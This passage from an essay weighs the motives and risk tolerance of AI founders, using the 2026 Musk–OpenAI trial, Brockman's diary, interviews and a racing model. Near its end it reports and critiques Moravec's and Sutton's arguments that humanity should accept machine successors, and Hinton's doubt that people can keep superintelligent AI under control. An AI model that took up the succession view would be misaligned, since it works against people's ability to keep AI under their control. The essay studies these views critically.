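The story about the children has weaker support. OpenAI's 2024 post does not include it. Sutskever and Brockman do not mention it in "Honest Thoughts" either, although their warning about dictatorship would have been a natural place for it. They were trying hard not to lose Musk, so the omission is only weak evidence against the story.

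Altman told the story under oath in 2026. According to Axios, he testified that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death, which is a stronger claim than that Musk talked about it. The title of Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* comes from Altman's description of a conversation between them. The evidence for what Musk said therefore consists of accounts that people he was suing gave more than eight years later.

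Even if both stories are accurate, they do not mean quite what OpenAI implies. If Musk wanted shares to pay for a city on Mars, he was pursuing a different grand ambition and need not have wanted to control AGI. Many business owners who were suddenly asked who would inherit their shares would name their children, and Musk may have given that ordinary answer without thinking about how strange it sounds when the business is AGI. A bad past experience is also a familiar reason for wanting control. Lew Cirne had no ambition to control humanity's future, but after losing control of Wily Technology he kept control of New Relic.

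### Brockman's diary

While the founders were bargaining over control of AGI, Brockman was thinking about his own fortune. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote in August 2017, in an entry that Musk's lawyers made famous. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial. The Republic quotes another 2017 passage in which he wrote that perhaps they should "just flip to a for profit" and that "Making the money for us sounds great and all".

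Another entry is about a choice that Brockman called "a fork in the road" in his testimony. The founders could cede total control of OpenAI to Musk or go ahead with plans to raise capital. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* dates the entry to August 21, 2018, but Musk had resigned in February 2018, so the year must be 2017.

Brockman testified that he had meant a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. He was conceding that he wanted the money, but not that he wanted it more than anything else, and other records suggest that he was prepared to do without it. In "Honest Thoughts", he and Sutskever told Musk that they would happily "give up on the equity, personal control, make ourselves easily firable" to work with him. They made the offer partly to keep a donor, so it deserves some suspicion.

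Brockman's diary is better evidence. In November 2017 he ranked three ways forward: a for-profit with a suitable control structure, then a well-funded nonprofit, and last "us quitting and doing our own thing". He preferred the nonprofit, which offered no obvious path to a billion dollars, to leaving for a company of his own that might have made him rich. He also preferred it to working inside Tesla. He never had to settle for his second choice, because OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019.

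The diary also contains traces of other motives. Brockman noted that "right now we have this great position of power", which could disappear very quickly. After a meeting about fundraising, he looked forward to showing Musk that he and his colleagues could "outperform him even at something he's great at". Wanting to impress Musk is different from wanting to be remembered by later generations.

Musk's lawyers used the diary mainly to argue that Brockman had deceived Musk. Brockman wrote that he could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.) He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". According to a court order on FindLaw, he wrote this after he and Altman had told Musk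 that they remained committed to the nonprofit. OpenAI replies that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted the terms of commitment Musk wanted, and that the diary shows them refusing to make a false promise.

Musk's side also quoted selectively. One of its filings used notes from a September 2017 call to present him as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic. In the full notes, he was asking how to move from a nonprofit to a philanthropic kind of company.

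In the published passages, Brockman weighs money against honesty and his obligations to Musk, but not against the danger of the technology. He may not have seen a conflict between getting rich and keeping AGI safe, or he may have considered it in pages that neither side's lawyers found useful.

### Brockman's promise not to race

Brockman came close to stating a risk tolerance in an email to Musk on January 31, 2018. Musk had just written that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered with a plan to expand that included more safety work. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote, and added that they were "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

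Brockman in effect refuses here to accept more danger in order to win. The passage also shows that at least one founder understood that nobody can enjoy winning after extinction. But Brockman placed it under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", and wrote that they needed to "communicate" this outlook. He may have held the principle sincerely and still found it useful for recruiting staff and winning over governments. He did not say what level of risk would make OpenAI stop.

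Musk's email of the same day contains one of the few hints of a concern for reputation. He threatened to reduce his public association with OpenAI unless matters improved, because he would not accept a situation in which "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality". If Musk had wanted only credit for AGI, he could have left his name on the project and let others do the work. But he didn't want his name on something he didn't run, which looks more like a desire for control than for a legacy. He may also have wanted to avoid blame for a project he expected to fail.

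### Amodei's note about Brockman

Amodei worked at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic. He wrote in private notes, which reporters later obtained, that Brockman wanted "money and power". Brockman disputes this.

The note shows what Amodei thought, but it is only secondhand evidence of what Brockman wanted. Its first half matches Brockman's diary. The second half has less support, because a remark about a "position of power" during a negotiation may only mean bargaining strength.

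Amodei took part in the quarrels he recorded. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reports that he and his co-founders left OpenAI in late 2020 over safety concerns, but also after "jockeying over more classic corporate issues such as power and credit". Someone competing with a colleague for influence will notice that colleague's ambition more readily than his own. The same caution applies to Sutskever and Brockman's description of Musk, and to Altman's.

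### The 2026 trial

OpenAI's founders testified about their motives in a three-week federal trial in Oakland, California, that began in late April 2026. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted both profit from OpenAI and power over it. As evidence, he said that Musk had tried early on to get a stake large enough to run the company, or else to merge it into Tesla.

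Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, attacked Altman's credibility. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that when Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied that he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. Few honest people could answer differently, so the exchange is little help in deciding whether to believe his account of Musk. Musk also had a motive to slant his testimony, since he owned a competitor and was asking the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

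Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who appeared as an expert witness for Musk, addressed danger more directly than the founders did. He called the safety of AI an unsolved scientific problem. He testified that the first companies to reach AGI might control most of the world's economic activity, and that stakes that large "may lead to safety being a secondary consideration". He was describing how the prospect of profit could affect companies in general, and did not claim to know what any founder wanted. Under cross-examination he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI.

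The verdict did not resolve the dispute about motives, so no court has confirmed OpenAI's claim that Musk wanted to own AGI or Musk's claim that the founders wanted to get rich. On May 18, the nine-member advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that the jurors ruled only on whether he had met the three-year deadline, not on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed his claims. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal.

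### Control, danger and fear of a rival

Nobody in the released records chooses a higher chance of human extinction in exchange for fame, control or the pleasure of discovery. The closest example is in "Honest Thoughts", where Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years "drive our decisions". They said this was why they had not pushed Musk on control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared themselves to AI experts who ignore safety because they don't really believe they will succeed in building AGI.

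Two builders said that a personal reward had led them to neglect a danger they considered enormous. But the reward was money, and the danger was dictatorship, which would leave people alive. They also raised their concern before signing anything, at the risk of losing the project's main donor. Their confession fits motivated reasoning better than a high risk tolerance, since they describe failing to think about the danger rather than judging it worth accepting.

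Fear of a rival explains much of what the founders wrote about control, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues shows why this fear is hard to tell apart from ambition. Mara's enmity, the share of value she loses when a rival wins, was 0.33 when she valued control at 50. If she instead wants nothing for herself but believes that a future under her rival would be worth 67 rather than 100, her enmity is still 0.33, and she would skimp on safety by the same amount in the same race. Musk's anxiety about DeepMind, or Altman's preference for anyone but Google, could make either man as dangerous a competitor as a desire to rule would.

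A builder who fears tyranny should welcome an arrangement that gives nobody absolute control, even at some personal cost, while one who wants control should resist it. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman proposed looking for such an arrangement, and Musk ended the discussion within minutes. This is some evidence that fear of tyranny was not his only motive. The evidence would be stronger if he had said that he objected to sharing power, but the reason he gave was that he did not want to pay for a startup that his partners might take elsewhere. Altman's support for the nonprofit is also hard to interpret. The nonprofit gave nobody absolute control, but it kept Musk from becoming chief executive, and Altman's colleagues said that Altman wanted that title himself.

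The founders were also arguing years before they had anything very dangerous to release. In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's proudest achievement was a program that could beat a professional at a video game. The decisions in these emails are about shares, board seats and job titles, not whether to switch on a system that might kill people. Private messages from the weeks before the release of a powerful model would be better evidence of risk tolerance, particularly if a safety team had asked for a delay and a rival was about to announce its own model. The lawsuit was about a broken promise to a charity, so neither side had much reason to look for such messages.

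## What AI builders have said in public

The OpenAI emails show people bargaining with one another. In public, AI builders explain themselves to investors, future employees, regulators and critics at the same time, so they usually give reasons that strangers can approve of. Their unflattering remarks are therefore the most interesting. A remark about a reward is also stronger evidence if the speaker mentions the danger in the same passage, because it may show whether they would accept the danger to get the reward.

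### Hinton and the appeal of discovery

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes the conversation at the Royal Society in London in which Geoffrey Hinton used the phrase "too sweet" with Nick Bostrom. Hinton, then at Google, was there to give the keynote speech at a meeting of AI researchers. Earlier that day, Bostrom had complained that people either think controlling AI is probably hopeless or think the problem will solve itself. He said both views imply that nobody needs to make an effort now.

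Hinton told Bostrom that he was in the hopeless camp and that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people", Hinton replied. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said with an awkward smile that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

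Hinton names a danger here and says that he works on AI anyway because discovery attracts him. His statement therefore supports both halves of the claim about non-monetary rewards, which few others do. But the danger he had in mind was oppression by governments, not extinction, and he thought it was at least 55 years away, when he would be over 120. A danger is easier to accept when other people will have half a century to deal with it. A few minutes later, Khatchadourian asked him whether anyone could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents, and said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. So he also had doubts about control, but did not mention them when he explained why he does the work.

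Hinton said in 2023 that when people asked how he could work on dangerous technology, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about technically sweet problems, but that he no longer did so. He had just left Google to warn about AI, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying "I console myself with the normal excuse", which was that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He was now relying on one of the usual arguments he had set aside in 2015, though he called it an excuse.

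By the end of 2025 Hinton's account had changed again. Zhao (2025) asked him in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* whether he regretted his part in AI. Hinton said he had no guilty regret, the kind people feel when they knew at the time that they were doing wrong. He said he had expected AI to be mainly good when he was helping to develop it and "wasn't very aware of the risks", and that he would do the same again with the same knowledge.

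This does not fit well with what he told Bostrom. He may have been thinking of the 1980s, when he did some of his most important work, or only of the risk that machines will take over. But in 2015 he expected governments to terrorise people with AI, and he stayed at Google for another eight years. The 2015 remark is probably the better guide to his motives, because he made it before he had much to regret.

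Hinton also told Zhao that without him AI might have arrived "a week or two" later. If he is right, almost any reward would justify taking part under Mara's formula, because staying out would hardly change the risk. But Hinton also recalled in the interview that perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on these ideas when he and his colleagues were developing them, 20 or 40 years ago, which gives some reason to doubt his estimate. If a hundred people had shared forty years of work equally, losing one would have delayed the work by about five months, and Hinton did far more than an equal share. Somebody else might soon have found the same ideas, though, so nobody can calculate the real delay.

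Hinton's view of the danger has become much darker since 2015. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity once superintelligence arrives. In a 2023 interview on WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said it was "not unreasonable" to think we would be better off without the technology, but that competition between nations made it far too late to stop. He was still considering that possibility in November 2026, according to the headline of TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it*. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he warned an audience in Toronto the same month about how little time remains to make AI safe.

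He is still drawn to discovery. When Zhao asked what a young researcher should do today, he recommended work on safety, but added that, purely from curiosity, it would be exciting to look for another idea as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such an idea would probably bring superintelligence closer.

Hinton was curious mainly about the brain, not about making a new kind of mind. He told Zhao that his mission had always been to understand how the brain learns, that he had "sort of failed", and that the technology was a side effect. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that other researchers pursue "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images, and do not start by asking what will become of humanity. Hinton thinks the owners of the companies want short-term profits. Researchers like these work on the next problem without asking about the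 risk, as many of Rotblat's colleagues did at Los Alamos, so they don't decide that a discovery is worth a 10 percent risk of extinction.

### Musk's wish to be alive to see it

Musk presented Grok 4, a new model from his company xAI, in a livestream on July 9, 2025, a few weeks after he said he would rather be a participant than a spectator. According to *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025), he admitted that it was somewhat unnerving to have an intelligence far greater than our own. He asked, "Will this be bad or good for humanity?" and predicted that it would most likely be good. Then he said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

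Hetzner's article includes Musk's hopeful forecast, but its headline leaves it out, which makes him sound more reckless than he was. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports both his comment that making an AI smarter than humans is frightening and his forecast that the result would probably be good.

Musk did not say that he would bring about a bad outcome in order to watch it. People usually reconcile themselves to things they can't prevent, and he had already argued that AI was coming with or without him. He also did not say how bad an outcome he had in mind. He could have been thinking of people losing their purpose as much as of people dying, since he predicted in the same presentation that an economy run by humans would one day seem quaint, and he would have very little time to watch an outcome that killed everyone.

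Musk wanted to witness AI, and that wish affects the risk a builder accepts much less than a wish to create it does. Still, it is striking that he consoled himself with his own experience and did not mention what anyone else might lose. The setting may partly explain this. He was selling a product, and a system that might decide the fate of humanity sounds more impressive than a slightly better chatbot. The day before, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked Jews on his social network, so he also had reason to want attention on the distant future.

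### Altman's pride in the discovery

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, the interviewer observed that people had attached many motives to OpenAI and asked Altman for "the Sam Altman reason" for starting it. Altman said that building AGI, if they could make it a net good for the world, would be among "the most exciting, interesting, impactful, positive things anybody could ever do". He said he had worked in an AI lab as a student, when nothing worked, and had "always thought it was the coolest thing". Later he said he had wanted "to run an AGI research lab and figure out how to make AGI" and had not expected to run a big consumer internet company.

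These are fairly clear statements of a creation motive, mixed with a wish to do good. Altman also wanted to run the laboratory, but many scientists want that without wanting power over the world. In this answer he mentioned danger only indirectly, through the condition that AGI should be a net good. He was more direct about regulation. He said the world was probably not going to require safety tests for the most advanced models, which was "a little bit scary", but "probably it'll be fine". If he believes that, he does not think he is accepting a high risk for the sake of excitement.

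He spoke with more pride to reporters who met him at OpenAI's headquarters the following winter. He said he tells friends that his job was the most fun in the world until OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Before that, he and his colleagues were making "massive scientific discoveries", and he thought they had made "the most important piece of scientific discovery in, I don't know, many decades". He added that the decisions had become very difficult since the launch. He did not mention a risk of catastrophe in this passage.

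This does not show that Altman wants a place in history, because people can be proud of important work without wanting anyone to know about it. A codebreaker who shortened a war might have been proud of it all her life, even though she could never tell her family. To learn whether Altman wants fame, we would have to ask how he would feel if OpenAI had made the same discovery in secret and another company had later received the credit. If he would be just as happy, he does not want fame. If he would mind because his friends and rivals would think less of him, he wants status now. He has a legacy motive only if he would mind that people a hundred years from now would not know his name.

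His statements fit a creation motive better than a desire for fame. The launch of ChatGPT made him famous, and he says the fun stopped that day. He told Stratechery that attending the World Economic Forum at Davos had made him feel like "a genuine celebrity" and that he did not enjoy it. This complaint is weak evidence, because famous people often complain about fame and few give it up, but it is consistent with his account of the job.

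### The "ring of power"

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, but no one was hurt. That afternoon he published a blog post trying to explain the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes his explanation that "once you see AGI you can't unsee it". He compared the effect to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its wearer power over others and corrupts almost everyone who touches it. He said the ring was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", which "makes people do crazy things", and not AGI itself.

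In this post, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that a desire for control affects people in the AI industry and makes them behave badly. He did not clearly say whether it had affected him. He called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation", but according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, he also wrote that he was proud of having resisted Musk's push for one-sided control of OpenAI. Readers could easily conclude that other people wanted control and that he had kept it from them. The post is therefore as much an account of his rivals as a confession, and he was about to face one of them, Musk, in court.

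Altman's solution was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". Individuals would have more power, and democratic systems would stay in control. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder" without having all the power. This differs sharply from his private proposal to Musk in 2015 that "the 5 of us would decide". He may have changed his mind in eleven years, or learned that the earlier version sounds bad. PC Gamer asks why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim is to make AI democratic. The phrase "a voice" also understates his position, because the head of OpenAI has a large say in what its systems will refuse to do and when the public gets them.

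Altman's post acknowledges danger, but in general terms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted its sentence "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified." Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes the reason that followed, that we are witnessing the largest change to society in a long time, "and perhaps ever". This is a reason to be anxious about upheaval, but it is a much weaker warning than his 2015 statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

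He repeated the message about control in August 2026, when he warned on David Senra's podcast against leaving AI in the hands of a few companies or people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). On November 30 he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they call human control "both the reason to keep building AI" and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also argue that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power. On that view, building a powerful system is a way to stop anyone else from having too much power, but someone who wanted power for himself could make the same argument.

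### What other company heads say about who should decide

Altman's rival Amodei also says that AI builders should not be the ones to decide. In November 2025 an interviewer on *60 Minutes* asked him who had elected him and Altman to make decisions about AI for everyone. "No one", he answered. "Honestly, no one." He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as a reason for regulation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he also lists AI companies among the groups that might use powerful AI to seize power, though he admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say.

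Hassabis has proposed an international research centre for AGI, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, with a separate body to watch for dangerous projects. Khatchadourian reports that when Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google, Google had to agree never to use their work for espionage or defence, and to have an ethics board oversee the research as it came closer to achieving AI. These terms restrained Google and let the founders influence what happened to their invention after they sold it, so the founders could have asked for them out of conscience or a desire for control.

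Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company Meta, published an essay called *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025. He wrote that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, while Meta would let people use it for whatever they value in their own lives. He acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and said that Meta would have to be careful about which systems it released for anyone to copy and modify.

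All four men say that power over AI should be spread widely, and all four lead companies that are racing to build it, though Amodei wants governments to slow the race. They may all be sincere. Sutskever and Brockman showed in 2017 that builders can fear a dictatorship enough to risk losing their main donor over it. But nobody who hoped to control AGI would say so to a television audience, and a public denial carries no risk for the speaker. A builder who distrusts his rivals may also want to win the race so that he can share the power afterwards, and he could then be as dangerous a competitor as one who wanted to rule.

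### Recognition and being remembered

Hinton has spoken about wanting recognition, a motive related to legacy. After winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, he told CBS News in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* that he had "dreamt about winning one for figuring out how the brain works". He said he hadn't figured it out but had won one anyway. Many scientists must have had the same dream. He was describing a prize in his own lifetime, for a discovery about the brain that would not have endangered anybody.

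He also plays down his importance. He told Zhao that the media love to attribute a discovery to one person, and that in science this is "nearly always nonsense". He considered Newton and Einstein exceptions, but not himself. This looks like the opposite of a legacy motive, and it may well be modesty. But he has come to fear his own work, so he has an unusual reason to give away credit for it, because doing so reduces his share of the blame.

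In the same interview, Hinton said he thinks the heads of big technology companies imagine superintelligent AI as a brilliant assistant who does everything while they give the orders, like the captain in *Star Trek*, and "get all the credit and the money". He cited no executive who had said this. Under the four grades of evidence, the motive is assumed, although Hinton has met many of these executives.

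Altman's claims about OpenAI are easier to document. The Decoder summarises one passage of his April post as saying that many companies claim to change the world and OpenAI actually did. That is a boast about OpenAI's effect, and it does not show whether he cares if anyone remembers who ran it. The codebreaker could have said much the same about her unit.

### Machines as heirs

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as humanity's children and successors. He predicted that they would first work for us and later, like grown children, leave to seek their own fortunes, while humanity, their aged parents, would "silently fade away". He thought very little need be lost, because he saw a person as a pattern of thought and memory, and the body as only the machinery that carries it. In his view, machines that inherited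 our culture would therefore be our descendants in the way that matters most. He also expected them to be able to remember almost everything about us, and to find it useful to do so.

In *Robot* (1999) Moravec went further and wrote that we should give these descendants every advantage and "bow out" when we can no longer contribute. Few builders have accepted humanity's disappearance so openly. His promise that the machines will remember us resembles a legacy that survives human extinction. In Mara's formula, such a legacy greatly raises the risk a builder will accept. But Moravec was writing about the memory of humanity as a whole, not of the engineers who made the machines.

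Richard Sutton is closer to today's AI. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and he led a DeepMind office in Canada for several years. In *AI Succession*, a talk he gave in Shanghai in 2023, he argued that people should prepare for machine successors instead of resisting them. He explained why in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

- No single authority decides what humanity does.
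- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by AI. He also said that we can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

Hinton doubts that less intelligent things can control more intelligent ones for long, which is almost the same as Sutton's last premise. Hinton finds this alarming. His proposal reverses Moravec's picture of AI as humanity's children, making the AI a mother who cares for humans as her babies. Humans would no longer be in charge, but they would survive. Hinton and Sutton mostly agree that power will pass to AI, but they disagree about whether humanity's survival is worth insisting on.

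Sutton's four steps do not settle that disagreement. Even if succession is inevitable, it might be a disaster, and delaying it for a few centuries might do a great deal of good. The comparison with children also has a weakness, since parents die of old age and their children do not cause it. If machines pushed humans aside within a few years, they would cut short the lives of people alive now. Moravec could reply that human minds might move into machines and live on there, but that would help only if the copies were conscious and people chose to move.

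We can't infer what the heads of the leading companies want from these two men's views, because Moravec influenced the field mostly through his ideas and Sutton does not run one of the big laboratories. Altman and Brockman take the opposite position, writing in their November essay that we must preserve humanity's control over its own future. In 2015 Sutton also thought that AI might not arrive soon. Khatchadourian reports that Sutton gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10 percent chance of never arriving.

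### Clune's reasons for building self-improving AI

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to work on AI that improves itself. Many people consider this the most dangerous kind of AI because each version could help to build a more capable one. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* (2026), Clune tells worried readers "I am one of you" and says he has lost sleep over the question on many nights. He does not cite discovery, power or fame as reasons for his work.

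He gives three reasons. First, he thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. Superintelligence could cure all diseases, end poverty, educate everyone almost for free and repair the damage we do to nature. He writes about parents saying goodbye to children who are dying of leukaemia. Second, he believes humanity will make self-improving AI whatever he does, so he should help make it as safe as possible. Third, he thinks the same methods can make AI safer. He points to some that he and others at the company have worked on, which automatically find unexpected abilities and failures in advanced models so that developers can understand and fix them.

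There is good reason to take Clune's concern seriously. It is older than his company, so he didn't invent it to defend his business. He co-authored a 2020 paper on the safety of open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing new and surprising results, and a 2024 paper in *Science* that called on humanity to manage extreme risks from AI. He also names the danger throughout the essay.

Hassabis gave a similar explanation to the Royal Society in 2015. He compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme and said its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it "to solve everything else". He hoped to build artificial scientists that could tackle climate change, disease and poverty. The first goal would appeal to people who love discovery, and the second to people who want to do good.

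In Mara's decision, Clune's first reason makes success more valuable for everybody. Suppose Mara wants nothing for herself but thinks that superintelligence would raise the value of the world from 100 to 150. If the world is safe without her system, she would accept up to a 33.3 percent risk of extinction, as she would for a legacy worth 50. A builder with no selfish motive can therefore accept a very high risk. Clune states no limit and gives no probability of disaster. He says at the beginning of the essay that the benefits outweigh the risks, but by the last paragraph he says only that they are "more likely" to do so.

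His second reason is a better argument for working on safety than for founding another company. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with no information about capabilities, μ at 1 and full enmity, adding a fifth team raises the probability of disaster from 75 to 80 percent. Careful intentions help in that model only if they make the teams care less about who wins, so it would not be enough for Clune to reply that the field needs careful people. His third reason has a similar problem, since researchers can look for weaknesses in other companies' models without building a self-improving system themselves.

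These gaps do not prove that he has a hidden motive. He may think that safety researchers can learn the most at the frontier, or he may be wrong. His description of superintelligence includes exploring the stars and creating "entirely new types of amazing things", which suggests that he finds the technology exciting, but he presents these things as benefits to humanity, not as his own reward.

### How public statements mislead

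| Speaker | Date | Motive expressed | Danger acknowledged in the same passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Successor view | Yes, but he accepts humanity's disappearance |
| Hinton | 2015 | Creation | Yes, political terror after 2070 |
| Hassabis | 2015 | Creation and doing good | No |
| Hinton | May 2023 | "Someone else" argument | Yes, misuse by bad actors |
| Altman | March 2025 | Creation and doing good | Only indirectly |
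| Musk | July 2025 | Witnessing AI | Yes, with a forecast that AI will probably be good |
| Zuckerberg | July 2025 | Giving control to individuals | Yes, briefly |
| Sutton | 2025 | Successor view | Yes, but he thinks we can welcome succession |
| Amodei | November 2025 | Disclaims a right to control | Yes, a few people deciding for everyone |
| Altman | Winter 2025–26 | Pride in discovery | No |
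| Altman | April 2026 | Describes others' control motive and disclaims his own | Yes, in general terms |
| Clune | 2026 | Doing good and "someone else" argument | Yes, throughout |

Public speech can make builders look better than they are. Builders know that curing disease is a respectable reason to build AI and that wanting to rule or to be famous is not, so an ambitious builder and a selfless one will often give the same reasons in interviews. Company heads also speak with help from lawyers and publicists, and a careless sentence can end up in a lawsuit or drive employees away.

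The public record can also make AI builders look worse. Reporters and critics repeat a startling sentence far more often than the dull one before it, so they tend to leave out Musk's forecast that AI would probably be good. People also exaggerate to amuse an audience, or criticize themselves because it seems more honest than giving a noble explanation. Hinton was chatting among colleagues just before drinks when he told Bostrom that discovery was too sweet, and he may have chosen the wittiest of several true answers.

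Candid people suffer most from this. Some other researchers at the Royal Society that day may have loved discovery as much as Hinton did and worried less about the consequences. If Bostrom had asked them, they could have given the usual arguments, and nobody would quote them now.

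## What colleagues, reporters and biographers say about them

Colleagues and reporters can describe what AI builders leave out of their own statements, but they also misremember events, repeat gossip and hold grudges. How far to believe a story depends partly on how many people it passed through, whether its source is named, whether the builder disputes it and what the teller stands to gain. A story can be weak on one of these points and still be true. For example, an employee may ask a reporter to withhold her name because she could lose her career. Nor does a named source guarantee that a story is true, since a rival may lie on the record.

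### The New Yorker investigation of Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and he was back within a week. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent about a year and a half investigating him, and The New Yorker published their article in April 2026. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they say they interviewed more than a hundred people close to Altman and spoke to him more than a dozen times. They also drew on internal papers, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, who was on the board that fired Altman.

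Farrow and Marantz's boldest statement about motive is that most of their sources shared the judgement of Sutskever and Amodei that Altman has "a relentless will to power", which sets him apart even from other industrialists. The blogger John Gruber reprints the passage in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026). The phrase is the reporters' own summary, and they do not say how many people "most" means. Sutskever and Amodei knew Altman well, but both left OpenAI to found competitors, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes. Many of the other sources are unnamed, and NonZero Newsletter refers to the article's "tons of anonymous attestations" to Altman's duplicity.

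The quotation that follows the phrase is about honesty, not power. An unnamed board member calls Altman "unconstrained by truth" and describes someone who badly wants people to like him but hardly cares what happens when he deceives them. People lie to avoid arguments as well as to gain power. Gruber reprinted the board member's words, and an interviewer at The Verge called them the article's thesis and said he had read them 500 times, though he misquoted them slightly. Readers who see the line in all three places might think it came from three people rather than one.

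Agreement among a hundred people is also weaker evidence if they have been talking to one another. Farrow spent months checking lurid claims about Altman's private life and found nothing to support them. Yet he says in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that prominent executives had repeated one of these claims to him as something everybody knew. Musk's associates were circulating dossiers that, in Farrow's words, "kind of amount to nothing". These false rumours show how easily people in this industry come to accept a rival's accusation as fact. The complaints about Altman's honesty have much better support, since colleagues described particular conversations and kept notes at the time.

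Aaron Swartz, a programmer who joined the startup investor Y Combinator in the same group as Altman, told friends that nobody could ever trust Altman. Gruber, who knew Swartz, gives the warning considerable weight. But The New Yorker heard it from those friends, and Swartz died in 2013, two years before Altman proposed OpenAI to Musk.

Sutskever also said more generally that the people who end up in positions like Altman's tend to be interested in power. This is a claim about selection. If only two of ten people who could run an AI laboratory love power, but those two fight much harder for the job, one of them will probably get it. The control motive could then be common among heads of laboratories even if it is rare among AI researchers. The remark does not show that Altman loves power, and it applies equally to Sutskever, who later ran his own laboratory.

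### Power or a wish to please

Farrow's own view of Altman is milder than the phrase about a will to power suggests. When David Remnick, the host of the WNYC interview, asked what Altman wants, Farrow answered that Altman very often "wants what you want in this moment". Farrow thinks that Altman avoids conflict and usually believes what he is saying while he says it. He said, "I emerged from this reporting not thinking of Sam Altman as a villain". Remnick also told the reporters that Altman had said he was more interested in power than in money. Farrow did not respond to this, and Remnick's paraphrase is weaker evidence than a direct quotation from Altman would be.

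Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI board member who spoke on the record, gives a similar account. Landymore's *Janus Faced* quotes her as saying that Altman is "not this Machiavellian villain" but is "too caught up in his own self-belief". She thinks he convinces himself of his changing sales pitches.

The difference affects how much danger he would accept. A man with a will to power might knowingly run a high risk for the sake of control, while the man Yoon describes would convince himself, through motivated reasoning, that the risk was low. His tolerance for risk could be quite ordinary.

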